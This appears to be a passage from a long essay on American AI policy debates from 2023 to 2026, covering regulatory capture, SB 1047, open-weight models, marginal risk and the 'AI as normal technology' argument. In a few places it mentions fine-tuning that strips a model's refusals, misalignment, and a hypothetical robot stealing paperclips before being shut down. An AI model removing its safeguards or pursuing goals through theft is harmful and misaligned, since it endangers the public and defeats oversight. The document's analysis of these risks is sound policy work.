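Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a rule counts as captured only if an industry pushed it away from the public interest. The United States had no AI licensing law in 2023, so critics could only accuse companies of attempting capture. The companies' lobbying is the best place to look for evidence of an attempt.

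### What companies asked for

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), asked people who follow AI policy closely. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024: two with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation in the United States and Europe. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI. These came up most often:

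| Channel of influence | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding the researchers on whom officials rely | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting facts about models | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to famous executives and technical experts | 7 |
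| Media capture | Shaping press coverage | 7 |

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said AI developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses and so had little to protect, which is no longer true. The other said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. That is consistent with fixed compliance costs being small relative to training costs, at least for companies training their own frontier models.

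Most of the examples show industry seeking weaker rules or none. Interviewees described efforts to weaken the European Union's AI Act by raising its compute threshold, so that it would cover fewer models, and by widening its exemption for open-source models. A congressional staffer reported that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A month after Altman's testimony, for example, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to lighten the AI Act's demands on general-purpose systems.

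The open-source exemption is harder to classify than the rest. An interviewee who wanted strict rules saw it as a loophole, but Andreessen or Ng would say it protects the big laboratories' competitors. Calling it capture requires a view of the public interest, and the interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Most of them did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

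One former congressional staffer did describe something close to the bootlegger strategy. The staffer said large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to spend more to match them. A company could do this while also lobbying for weak rules, by supporting regulation in public and then pressing for a version it already satisfies.

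The interviews therefore give limited support to the view that companies mostly tried to weaken rules. The sample was small and, judging by the roles listed, included no startup founders or investors, who would have the most reason to notice barriers to entry. People at advocacy groups also tend to worry more about rules that are too weak. And we cannot tell from 15 mentions of agenda-setting how much the agenda changed.

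Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, gathered 13,698 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. After excluding mass mailings, comments of less than two pages and some other material, they used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material.

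This result counts against one form of capture, in which companies overwhelm a regulator with more information than it can assess. Only one of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed raised that possibility. Nine worried about companies withholding information, and a company that did so would also cite less in its comments, so the result is compatible with their concern. Citations also don't measure influence. Tran and colleagues point to earlier research in which businesses affected agencies' final rules more than other commenters did, and private meetings with officials produce no citations to count.

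### Good rules that also help a company

A rule may be good even if a company lobbies for it out of self-interest. Suppose a developer already pays to stop its model from helping people make biological weapons. It would gain from a law that made its rivals do the same, but the law might still be worth having. Platformer argued in November 2023 that not every safety rule is regulatory capture, and noted that even some challengers to the big companies wanted government to step in.

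Some of the warnings came from people with no product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, signed a statement in May 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Marcus asked the senators for more oversight than Altman did and complained that the companies' preferred plan was to ask people to trust them.

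Academics are not always independent of the industry, though, as the ten interviewees who raised academic capture would point out. *Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors, eight of whom listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research arm of the AI company Cohere among their affiliations. Their agreement that regulation is needed is weaker independent evidence than Hinton's or Marcus's.

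Anderljung and colleagues did try to limit the burden on small developers. They suggested exempting every model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and estimated that training at that threshold would cost about $100 million or more in computing. A compliance cost of $5 million would add at most about 5 percent to that bill. They also recommended subsidies for smaller organizations, waiting periods before officials could take jobs in the industry, and powers to stop licensed companies from abusing their dominance. They admitted that without such measures, licensing could concentrate power in those companies.

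Their own analysis pointed to two weaknesses in the exemption. Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computation, so they considered lowering the threshold over time, which would gradually bring in smaller developers. They also worried that someone could take an open model from just below the threshold and train it further. One possible solution was to set minimal requirements for releasing the weights of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth as much computation. At the same prices, those models would cost roughly $1 million to $10 million to train, which many startups could afford. The exemption would therefore have protected small developers who kept their models closed more than those who released the weights.

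### Howard's argument about power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made an argument that does not depend on anyone's motives. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, expanded a critical review he had written of a draft of *Frontier AI Regulation*, and one of that paper's authors, Yonadav Shavit, helped him strengthen it. Howard cared less than Andreessen about ordinary capture. If AI progress stalls, he wrote, licensing would be unnecessary and might lead to some capture, but "we can live with it". He was worried about the case in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. For that case, his argument runs roughly as follows:

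1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, whether a pen, a computer or an AI model, will never cause harm.
2. A government that insists on safe models must therefore keep people away from the models themselves and allow them only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.
3. People with the full model can retrain it, study it and use it to build better ones, so they pull further ahead of everyone else.
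4. Rich or ruthless groups will get a full model anyway, by spending $100 million or so to train one or by theft, bribery and blackmail. The public will not.
5. Such large differences in power have historically led to violence and the subjugation of whole societies.
6. If everyone had the full models, the well-meaning majority could find and counter threats better than a handful of companies could.

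Howard concluded that governments should support open models, regulate high-risk uses, and require disclosure when anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

The first premise does not fully support the second. Safety rules usually aim to make accidents rarer, and few guarantee anything. Anderljung and colleagues proposed no extra restrictions on models without severe risks. But Howard was right about the models that did pose such risks. If two developers trained identical models on identical data, only the one that kept its model closed could monitor users or withdraw the model later. A requirement for such control therefore prohibits open weights for those models, regardless of the cost of compliance or the size of the developer.

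His account of who would have access is also less stark than his conclusion. He warned that the frontier would belong to a few companies, but also pointed out that most governments and all of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford to train a frontier model. In a footnote he accepted that costs might rise but said hundreds of companies could still pay. The public would still be shut out, but hundreds of competing companies would be less threatening than three or four.

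The last step is the weakest. The first five premises show that restricting access does serious harm, but open access is safer only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Howard's main reason for expecting this was that most people are not "Bad Guys". For the worst harms, the number of attackers matters more than their proportion. Suppose 10 million people can run a model that would let one person start a deadly epidemic, and one in a million of them tries. Even if everyone else uses the same model to stop nine of the ten attempts, there is still an epidemic. Howard assumed that AI would become extraordinarily powerful, which makes concentrated control more dangerous but also increases the damage each attacker can do.

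Howard drew his examples from software, where outsiders can find a flaw and a fix can reach most users within days. A vaccine takes much longer to reach people. He did address biology, suggesting that governments could secure the machines that print DNA. He thought this would be a big job, but much smaller than controlling the world's computers. That may be right, and it is a better argument for open models than the good intentions of most users, but it works only if the defenses are ready before the models are.

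Howard also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But developers use their own models before release, and the OpenAI model that got onto the internet through a network fault in 2026 was an internal one. He advised governments to wait, partly because of a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1 percent. That forecast now looks far too confident. It also weakens his main argument, since there is less reason to fear a monopoly over such powerful AI if it is unlikely to be built.

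The two sides were closer on what to do if frontier models became cheap to build. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their system relied partly on training remaining expensive. If millions of people could build such models, they wrote, governments might need to put more effort into regulating how people use them and protecting society against dangerous uses, which is much of what Howard wanted from the start.

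## 2024: California's SB 1047 and open releases

The licensing debate of 2023 produced no American law. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that relied on liability instead of licensing. Companies could train and release frontier models without anyone's approval, but the state could sue them if they were careless about catastrophic risks. The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, both houses approved an amended version in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Wiener changed the bill so much that some of the best-known objections concern clauses that were not in the final version.

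### What the final bill required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached Newsom covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, adjusting its weights by training it on more data, also counted as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 further operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the two compute thresholds, but the dollar amounts would rise only with inflation.

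The bill targeted "critical harms": mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the same scale of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, and other harms of comparable severity. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for these harms. Before release, it had to run the tests, keep records that would let outsiders repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative of it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year.

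California's attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders. A customer's crime did not make a developer liable unless the developer had itself broken the rules.

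### Duties that follow the weights

Most of these duties were no harder to meet for a developer that published its weights than for one that kept them private. But a few applied to every copy of the model, including those on other people's computers.

| Duty in the final bill | Effect on copies that other people hold |
|---|---|
| Be able to shut the model down | None; covers only copies the developer controls |
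| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | None for derivatives outside the developer's control |
| Publish a protocol, keep test records, hire an auditor | The developer can comply whoever holds the weights |
| Take reasonable care that safeguards prevent critical harm | Covers all derivatives, but the developer can act only before release |
| Make harms traceable to the model, as far as reasonably possible | Covers all derivatives; hard to achieve once someone modifies a copy |
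| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Covers the risk from derivatives too |

The last duty mattered most. If tests showed that a model refused to help build a biological weapon, but that cheap fine-tuning removed the refusals and left a very capable assistant, a company selling access could control fine-tuning and watch for suspicious requests, and perhaps release the model lawfully. A company publishing the weights could do neither. It could try to remove dangerous material from the training data, but if that failed it would probably have to keep the weights private. The bill therefore allowed open release of large models without dangerous abilities, but came close to prohibiting it for models with dangerous abilities and easily removed safeguards. Howard had predicted much the same of the 2023 proposals.

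The bill's drafting left some doubt about whether a developer's duties covered lightly modified copies. A lightly fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so on a literal reading, the cheapest way of removing refusals did not produce a derivative. That looks like a drafting mistake, and a court might have rejected the literal reading because the developer's protocol also had to address the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

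Meta, the leading American publisher of open weights, had the most to lose. Its largest model in July 2024, Llama 3.1, had used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the bill's threshold, but Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* expected the next generation to cross it. The article, written before the August amendments, noted that a model useful for cyberattacks may be even more useful for defense, and that nobody knew whether a court would weigh such benefits when deciding if a risk was unreasonable. Because of that uncertainty, cautious company lawyers would advise against publishing. The final text did not settle how courts should treat the benefits. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill, told Understanding AI that any model the bill stopped ought to be stopped. His argument is persuasive if the law blocks only dangerous models,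 but much weaker if lawyers also hold back models whose danger is uncertain.

### Claims the final text did not support

The startup investor Y Combinator organized a letter warning that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The draft then required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, and that a wrong prediction about a model is not a lie. Legislators later removed the perjury clause, as an essay in Time acknowledged while still opposing the bill.

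The objection to the "kill switch" lasted longer. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose opinion carried weight in Congress, argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024) that programmers would stop building on open models if someone could delete them at any time. But Wiener had said a month earlier that the shutdown duty did not apply to models outside the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied in its own letter to Wiener that the July wording exempted only derivatives, not the original model, which was a fair reading. The final definition covered only models and derivatives that the developer controls, so the objection no longer applied.

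Andreessen Horowitz also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. But under the final text, a startup that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning did not count as a developer. The firm cited at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations as a sign that the law would soon reach startups, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and the three had been trained from scratch. Its point that some startups had raised well over $100 million was stronger. Any startup that spent that much on computing for a single model would have been covered, despite Wiener's flat assurance that startups were exempt.

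Wiener also said that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. But the final bill allowed penalties for an imminent threat, and court orders even where no harm had occurred. His statement that the bill did "nothing to stifle" open-source development was inaccurate, as was the claim that the bill banned it.

*California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024) was a reply to Li that Wiener's office had helped to arrange. In it, Bengio praised the bill for relying on developers' own risk assessments, then wrote in the next paragraph that companies must not grade their own homework. The annual audits partly reconcile the two statements, though auditors would have checked each company against a protocol it had written itself. Bengio was more convincing on open models. He described one that people were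 using on a large scale to generate child sexual abuse images, against its developer's terms of use, and noted that nobody could withdraw it.

### Objections that survived the amendments

Meta complained in June that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported. Mozilla (2024), writing with the open-source AI groups EleutherAI and Hugging Face, asked what "reasonable assurance" against critical harm could mean for a general-purpose tool. The final bill replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", a familiar term in negligence law. It also required courts to consider how a developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. That made the duty clearer, but most of those companies kept their weights private, so courts would have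 compared an open developer's protocol mostly with those of firms that can monitor their users.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made Meta's complaint on scientific grounds in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that standardized tests for dangerous capabilities did not yet exist, and that the bill concentrated on hypothetical disasters while neglecting discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes. She also expected developers to stop publishing weights if they were held responsible for other people's misuse. Eight California Democrats in the House then asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to Fortune (2024). Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a co-sponsor of the bill, replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that members of a gridlocked Congress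 were obstructing a state that was ready to act.

The missing standards made compliance uncertain but not impossible, because the final bill let developers choose their own tests and required them only to consider official guidance. A company with a large legal department can still handle that uncertainty more easily than a university can. The bill neglected discrimination and deepfakes, but other laws can deal with those, and Newsom signed more than a dozen AI bills that same month.

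NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) acknowledged the amendments but said the bill still had its main fault, regulating the development of models instead of their misuse. The letter's use-based position, which Britain adopted in 2022, is no better at stopping people who do not intend to obey the law.

### The veto and model size

Newsom accepted only part of the opponents' case. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve, allowed that California might have to act alone, and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. He objected to the bill's criteria for which models to cover. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the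 bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model.

These complaints call for different remedies. If small models can be dangerous, the obvious response is a wider law, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, whereas the bill covered too much if large models are mostly harmless. But the setting in which a company deploys a model matters less for the harms this bill addressed than for discrimination or medical error. For example, a chatbot sold for writing advertisements could still help someone design a pathogen.

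Wiener had defended the threshold as a way to decide which models needed testing, not as a sign that a model was dangerous. A threshold set too low would make companies run unnecessary tests, while one set too high would leave dangerous models untested. To avoid the second error, the May version of the bill also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Understanding AI reports that Wiener removed this capability test after heavy criticism and added the $100 million minimum. Newsom later faulted the resulting bill for looking only at size and cost.

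The dollar minimum created a further problem because computation becomes cheaper every year. If the price halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million in 2024 costs $25 million in 2028 and is no longer covered. A developer would then need 4 × 10^26 operations to reach the minimum, and better algorithms would let it do far more with them. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) had already objected in June that a competitor could train an equivalent model six months later and escape regulation. Andreessen Horowitz feared instead that growing training runs would bring more startups under the law. Both could happen, since rising budgets would bring in new models while falling prices exempted models as capable as those the law once covered.

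### Computation after pretraining

Newsom's doubts about size looked stronger within months. Developers had spent most of a language model's computation on pretraining, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. But OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 gained much of their ability from later training in step-by-step reasoning and from computing for longer before answering. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this undermines rules that treat the scale of pretraining as the main source of new capabilities.

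Two companies could start with the same model, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. One sells it as it is. The other uses 10^25 more operations to train it to reason, then lets it work for an hour on each hard problem. The second product may be far more capable, but its training total is only 6 × 10^25, well under SB 1047's threshold, because the hour of work counts as use, not training. A lower threshold would cover this model, but no count of training operations can measure what happens after training. If the weights are open, the developer also cannot limit how long the model works, because whoever runs it decides that.

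Caputo relied partly on reports that larger pretraining runs were yielding disappointing results, which other researchers disputed at the time. The threshold's weakness remains even if those reports were wrong. Caputo recommended greater transparency and closer attention to data, algorithms and the computation used to run models. The European Union's AI Act partly addresses the weakness by letting officials designate a powerful model that falls below the Act's compute threshold. This approach is less likely to become outdated than a fixed number, but it is also less predictable and gives officials more discretion. Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047 partly because it feared unchecked discretion.

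### The marginal-risk argument

Lofgren's letter cited a paper that gave opponents of restrictions a more rigorous argument than the complaints about kill switches. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked how much danger an open model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Their method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
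2. Establish how large the risk is without open models, for example with a search engine.
3. Establish how well existing defenses work against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the risk beyond that level.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the increase.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

A model that can list the steps for growing a virus may add little to the risk of a biological attack if a library book has the same list. The assessor must also ask whether the attacker could obtain the materials and whether a DNA supplier would notice the order. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies had skipped some parts of this analysis, and concluded that research was not yet good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models. They saw little sign of added risk from using open models to find software flaws, but considerably more from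 using them to make fake sexual images of real people.

That conclusion is easy to overstate, because a lack of good studies is not evidence that the added risk is small. The answer also depends on the baseline. If each new model becomes the baseline for the next, small additions can accumulate. SB 1047 contained its own version of the test, which handled this problem better than its critics recognized. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, but other covered models did not count as a source, so one company could not have excused a reckless release by pointing to another's. Capable models below the threshold did count, however, so the exclusion would have grown as small models improved.

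The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, applied similar reasoning in July 2024. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect and evaluate evidence of the risks and act if necessary. Lofgren used this advice against SB 1047, but it concerned the models that existed at the time, none of which the bill would have covered. The advice also assumed that officials would see a serious risk coming before someone published the weights that created it.

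### How much evidence to demand

In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Ben Brooks (2025), a Harvard fellow who previously ran public policy for the open-model company Stability AI, made a newer version of the argument. He accepted that open models are easier to misuse than closed ones and may be impossible to withdraw. But he objected to a consensus forming among companies as well as legislators that developers should publish weights only when better closed models exist. OpenAI had released an open model the same month, just before a stronger closed one, and Meta was holding back its largest model. Brooks feared a "digital feudalism" in which everyone rents essential technology from a few firms.

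On this view, governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only if the risk is unacceptable and a less burdensome remedy isn't available. For instance, banks can block payments to scammers, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. Brooks added that a risk estimate should count for less when confidence in it is low, and judged that the best models of 2025 gave bad actors negligible advantages.

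Demanding evidence has advantages. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe, and a government that acted on every imagined one would ban a great deal. It also protects against the previous year's "bootleggers", companies that want to handicap their rivals, because they have to produce more than a frightening story. The losses from precaution are also easy to overlook, as Thierer had warned.

But low confidence does not make a risk small. Suppose experts are sure that the chance of a disaster is 1 percent. If they become unsure, and think 0.1 percent and 10 percent equally likely, the average rises to about 5 percent. Uncertainty can be a reason to investigate before acting, but only if there is time. A government that wrongly delays an open release can allow it later. If it wrongly permits one, the first conclusive evidence of the mistake may be an epidemic, and the weights will still be in circulation.

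In the meantime, Brooks would accept, if necessary, requiring developers to have outsiders evaluate frontier models before release, share the findings with government institutes and document the decision to publish. These requirements are close to the testing and record-keeping in SB 1047. The remaining disagreement is over what should happen when a test goes badly and nobody is sure what the result means.

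After the veto, Newsom asked three academic leaders, including Li, for a report on how to proceed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took a middle position. Bommasani had also worked on the marginal-risk paper, and the report recommended that policymakers concentrate on marginal risk. But it rejected the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. Nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do, and policymakers can also learn from simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries. Tobacco and oil companies had withheld important evidence about their products. When the regulated companies hold most of the evidence, a legislature that waits for proof gives them a reason not to look for it or share it.

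Bommasani and colleagues found that the evidence of risk had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4. These results show that a good deal can change in the months a legislature spends waiting for better evidence, though they do not show that a novice could make a weapon, which takes more than answering questions.

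The report recommended rules that would produce evidence through published safety practices, outside evaluations, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. It called thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advised governments to be ready to change what they measure as well as the number they set. It conceded that transparency does not guarantee accountability. Timing also matters for open weights, because an incident report arrives after people have downloaded the model. Only an evaluation before release can inform the decision to publish. Senator Scott Wiener's office cited the report in support of SB 53, which became law that September without SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases. A developer that finds a dangerous capability must now disclose its assessment, but it may still publish the weights if its own safety framework allows it.

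## 2025: the argument that the risk is overstated

SB 1047 drew opponents who did not accept its assumptions about catastrophe. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, tried to give that view a firmer theoretical basis in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Kapoor had also co-written the 2024 paper on marginal risk. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades. They expect AI to become far more capable than it was in 2025 and think people can stay in control of it without drastic new policies.

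### Why capable models may change the world slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages that many forecasts treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and diffusion is the spread of those products as people and organizations rearrange their work around them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, so a sudden jump in what models can do need not cause a sudden jump in their effects.

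The argument's main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. Generative AI seemed to be on a similar path in August 2024, when about 40 percent of American adults used it, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

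They expect diffusion to be slower still where mistakes can cause serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but then missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the answer in testing but didn't help predict new cases. Self-driving cars improved through the same loop of practice and feedback that taught the program AlphaZero to play chess, but they took two decades rather than hours because safety limited how fast developers could expand each round of road tests.

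### From slow diffusion to resilience

Besides slow diffusion, Narayanan and Kapoor's policy argument depends on the claim that in most work that matters, AI acting alone will not do much better than people using AI. If so, people can keep control of AI with ordinary engineering, such as monitoring, audits and permissions limited to what a task requires.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that developers are badly placed to stop misuse, because harm depends on context that a model lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. Defenses therefore belong downstream, in email filters and web browsers or, for biological weapons, at the companies that sell synthetic DNA. The argument is weaker for requests that are alarming whoever sends them. A model can refuse to help make a virus spread more easily between people without knowing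 much else.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system does enormous harm that nobody intended, a "speculative risk". They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. Their example is an asteroid that seemed, in early 2025, to have a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. Because the label describes a kind of uncertainty, not the size of the danger, it supports research better than inaction. They doubt the danger because organizations test systems on small jobs before trusting them with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before putting it in charge of a factory.

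In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, including licensing, export controls and bans on open weights. They argue that the techniques are widely known, training keeps getting cheaper, and criminals ignore licensing rules. Even a successful policy would leave many products dependent on the same few models and exposed to the same flaws, as Windows computers were to worms in the 2000s. They prefer resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb a shock and keep working. Most of their proposals, such as incident reports, whistleblower protections and transparency rules, would help even if they are wrong about AI. They admit that encouraging open-weight releases might not, because it could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

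Their objection therefore applies to licensing and release bans. It hardly touches SB 53, which requires roughly the transparency and incident reporting they recommend.

Slow diffusion supports their forecasts about jobs and accidents, but not their view of misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce. They accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Their misuse argument depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tool. Their misalignment argument depends on the claim that danger arises mainly when organizations deploy AI, rather than while laboratories develop it. If both premises failed, resilience might still be the best policy available, but only because restrictions don't work.

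In the reply, Kapoor and Narayanan also define an extraordinary intervention as one that restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies that did not directly cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. SB 1047 fits the first two criteria but not the third, since it went through the legislature in the usual way. They see less of a problem with voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare, but they worry that stronger controls could keep expanding. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so a government determined to withhold a capability would have to restrict them too, and might then start deciding what researchers may publish. A statute can limit its own scope, but there would still be pressure to extend the restrictions to open weights.

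### LeCun's doubts about the method and Koonin's about enforcement

Yann LeCun doubts that current methods can produce dangerous autonomy at all. In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he argued that an autonomous system needs an internal model of the world to predict the results of its actions and plan ahead. He does not think language models will acquire one by getting bigger. In talks from 2023 he added an argument about errors. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has an independent chance e of sending the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

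(1 − e)^n

With e at 0.1 percent, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 percent chance of remaining correct, and an answer of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1 percent chance. The calculation is correct, but its assumptions are doubtful. A model that writes a program, runs it and gets an error message can fix the mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. If LeCun is right, the government has little reason to regulate language models for fear of losing control of them. It might still worry about misuse, because a human attacker can do the planning. LeCun's argument would also stop applying once somebody built the kind of system he thinks is necessary, and he left Meta to try to build one.

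The physicist Steven Koonin accepts that concern about AI's risks is warranted but opposes controls on its development. His *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a working paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes three obstacles to such controls. First, compliance is hard to verify. Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, but a data center training a dangerous model looks much like one forecasting the weather. Second, countries abandon agreements that become burdensome, and AI's military value makes restraint very burdensome. Third, AI's potential benefits to medicine, farming and science are so great that no government could hold back its development for long.

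Koonin would make American laboratories keep records of their models' capabilities, tests and incidents for a government body, but he would not require approval before release. He also sees merit in letting supervisors require fixes before a problem becomes a crisis, a power that California officials do not have under SB 53.

The verification argument is strongest for models of modest size. Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters trained on rented computers, and he writes that a bedroom can now be a laboratory. A frontier training run of 10^26 operations, by contrast, can occupy ten thousand chips for months, which at least gives inspectors something to look for. Koonin also raises a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect existing defenses against bioterrorism to work against attackers with AI. He warns that AI can help design new DNA sequences, which the databases used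 to screen orders might not recognize.

### What the critics reply

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that nonproliferation will fail. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* points out that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. But she objects that many opponents treat the policy's failure as if it removed the problem. She wants governments to build defenses during that delay, which she calls an "adaptation buffer." In cyber capabilities, the British estimate of July 2026 put open-weight models only four to seven months behind the frontier. A hospital that needs two years to replace its computer systems would have less than a third of that time.

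Other critics attack the comparison with earlier technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labor market of 2035. But the version posted on LessWrong argues that gradual effects do not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. That is logically correct, because a slow change can still have an unprecedented result. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will eventually do whatever people can do, including managing other AI systems. The history of electricity is no guide to that question, because electric motors never took over the work of management.

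Prospect (2025) objected that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, largely accept that its effects are unpredictable. They see this as a reason to prefer resilience, because a government cannot prevent harms it cannot foresee.

### The predictions in 2026

The forecast of slow economic effects has held up well. Thompson, who rejected the essay's view of safety, agreed in 2026 that average growth and unemployment below 5 percent were what one would expect from a normal technology. In November the historian of technology Lee Vinsel, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), called the adoption of generative AI boringly ordinary. Software is an exception. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Anthropic announced in May that its Claude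 models had written 80 percent of the code it merged. Programmers can usually test code immediately, which may explain why AI spread there in years instead of decades.

LeCun's argument about accumulating errors has held up badly. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In January 2026 the record was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, though with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra had published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI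 Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that the best models could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

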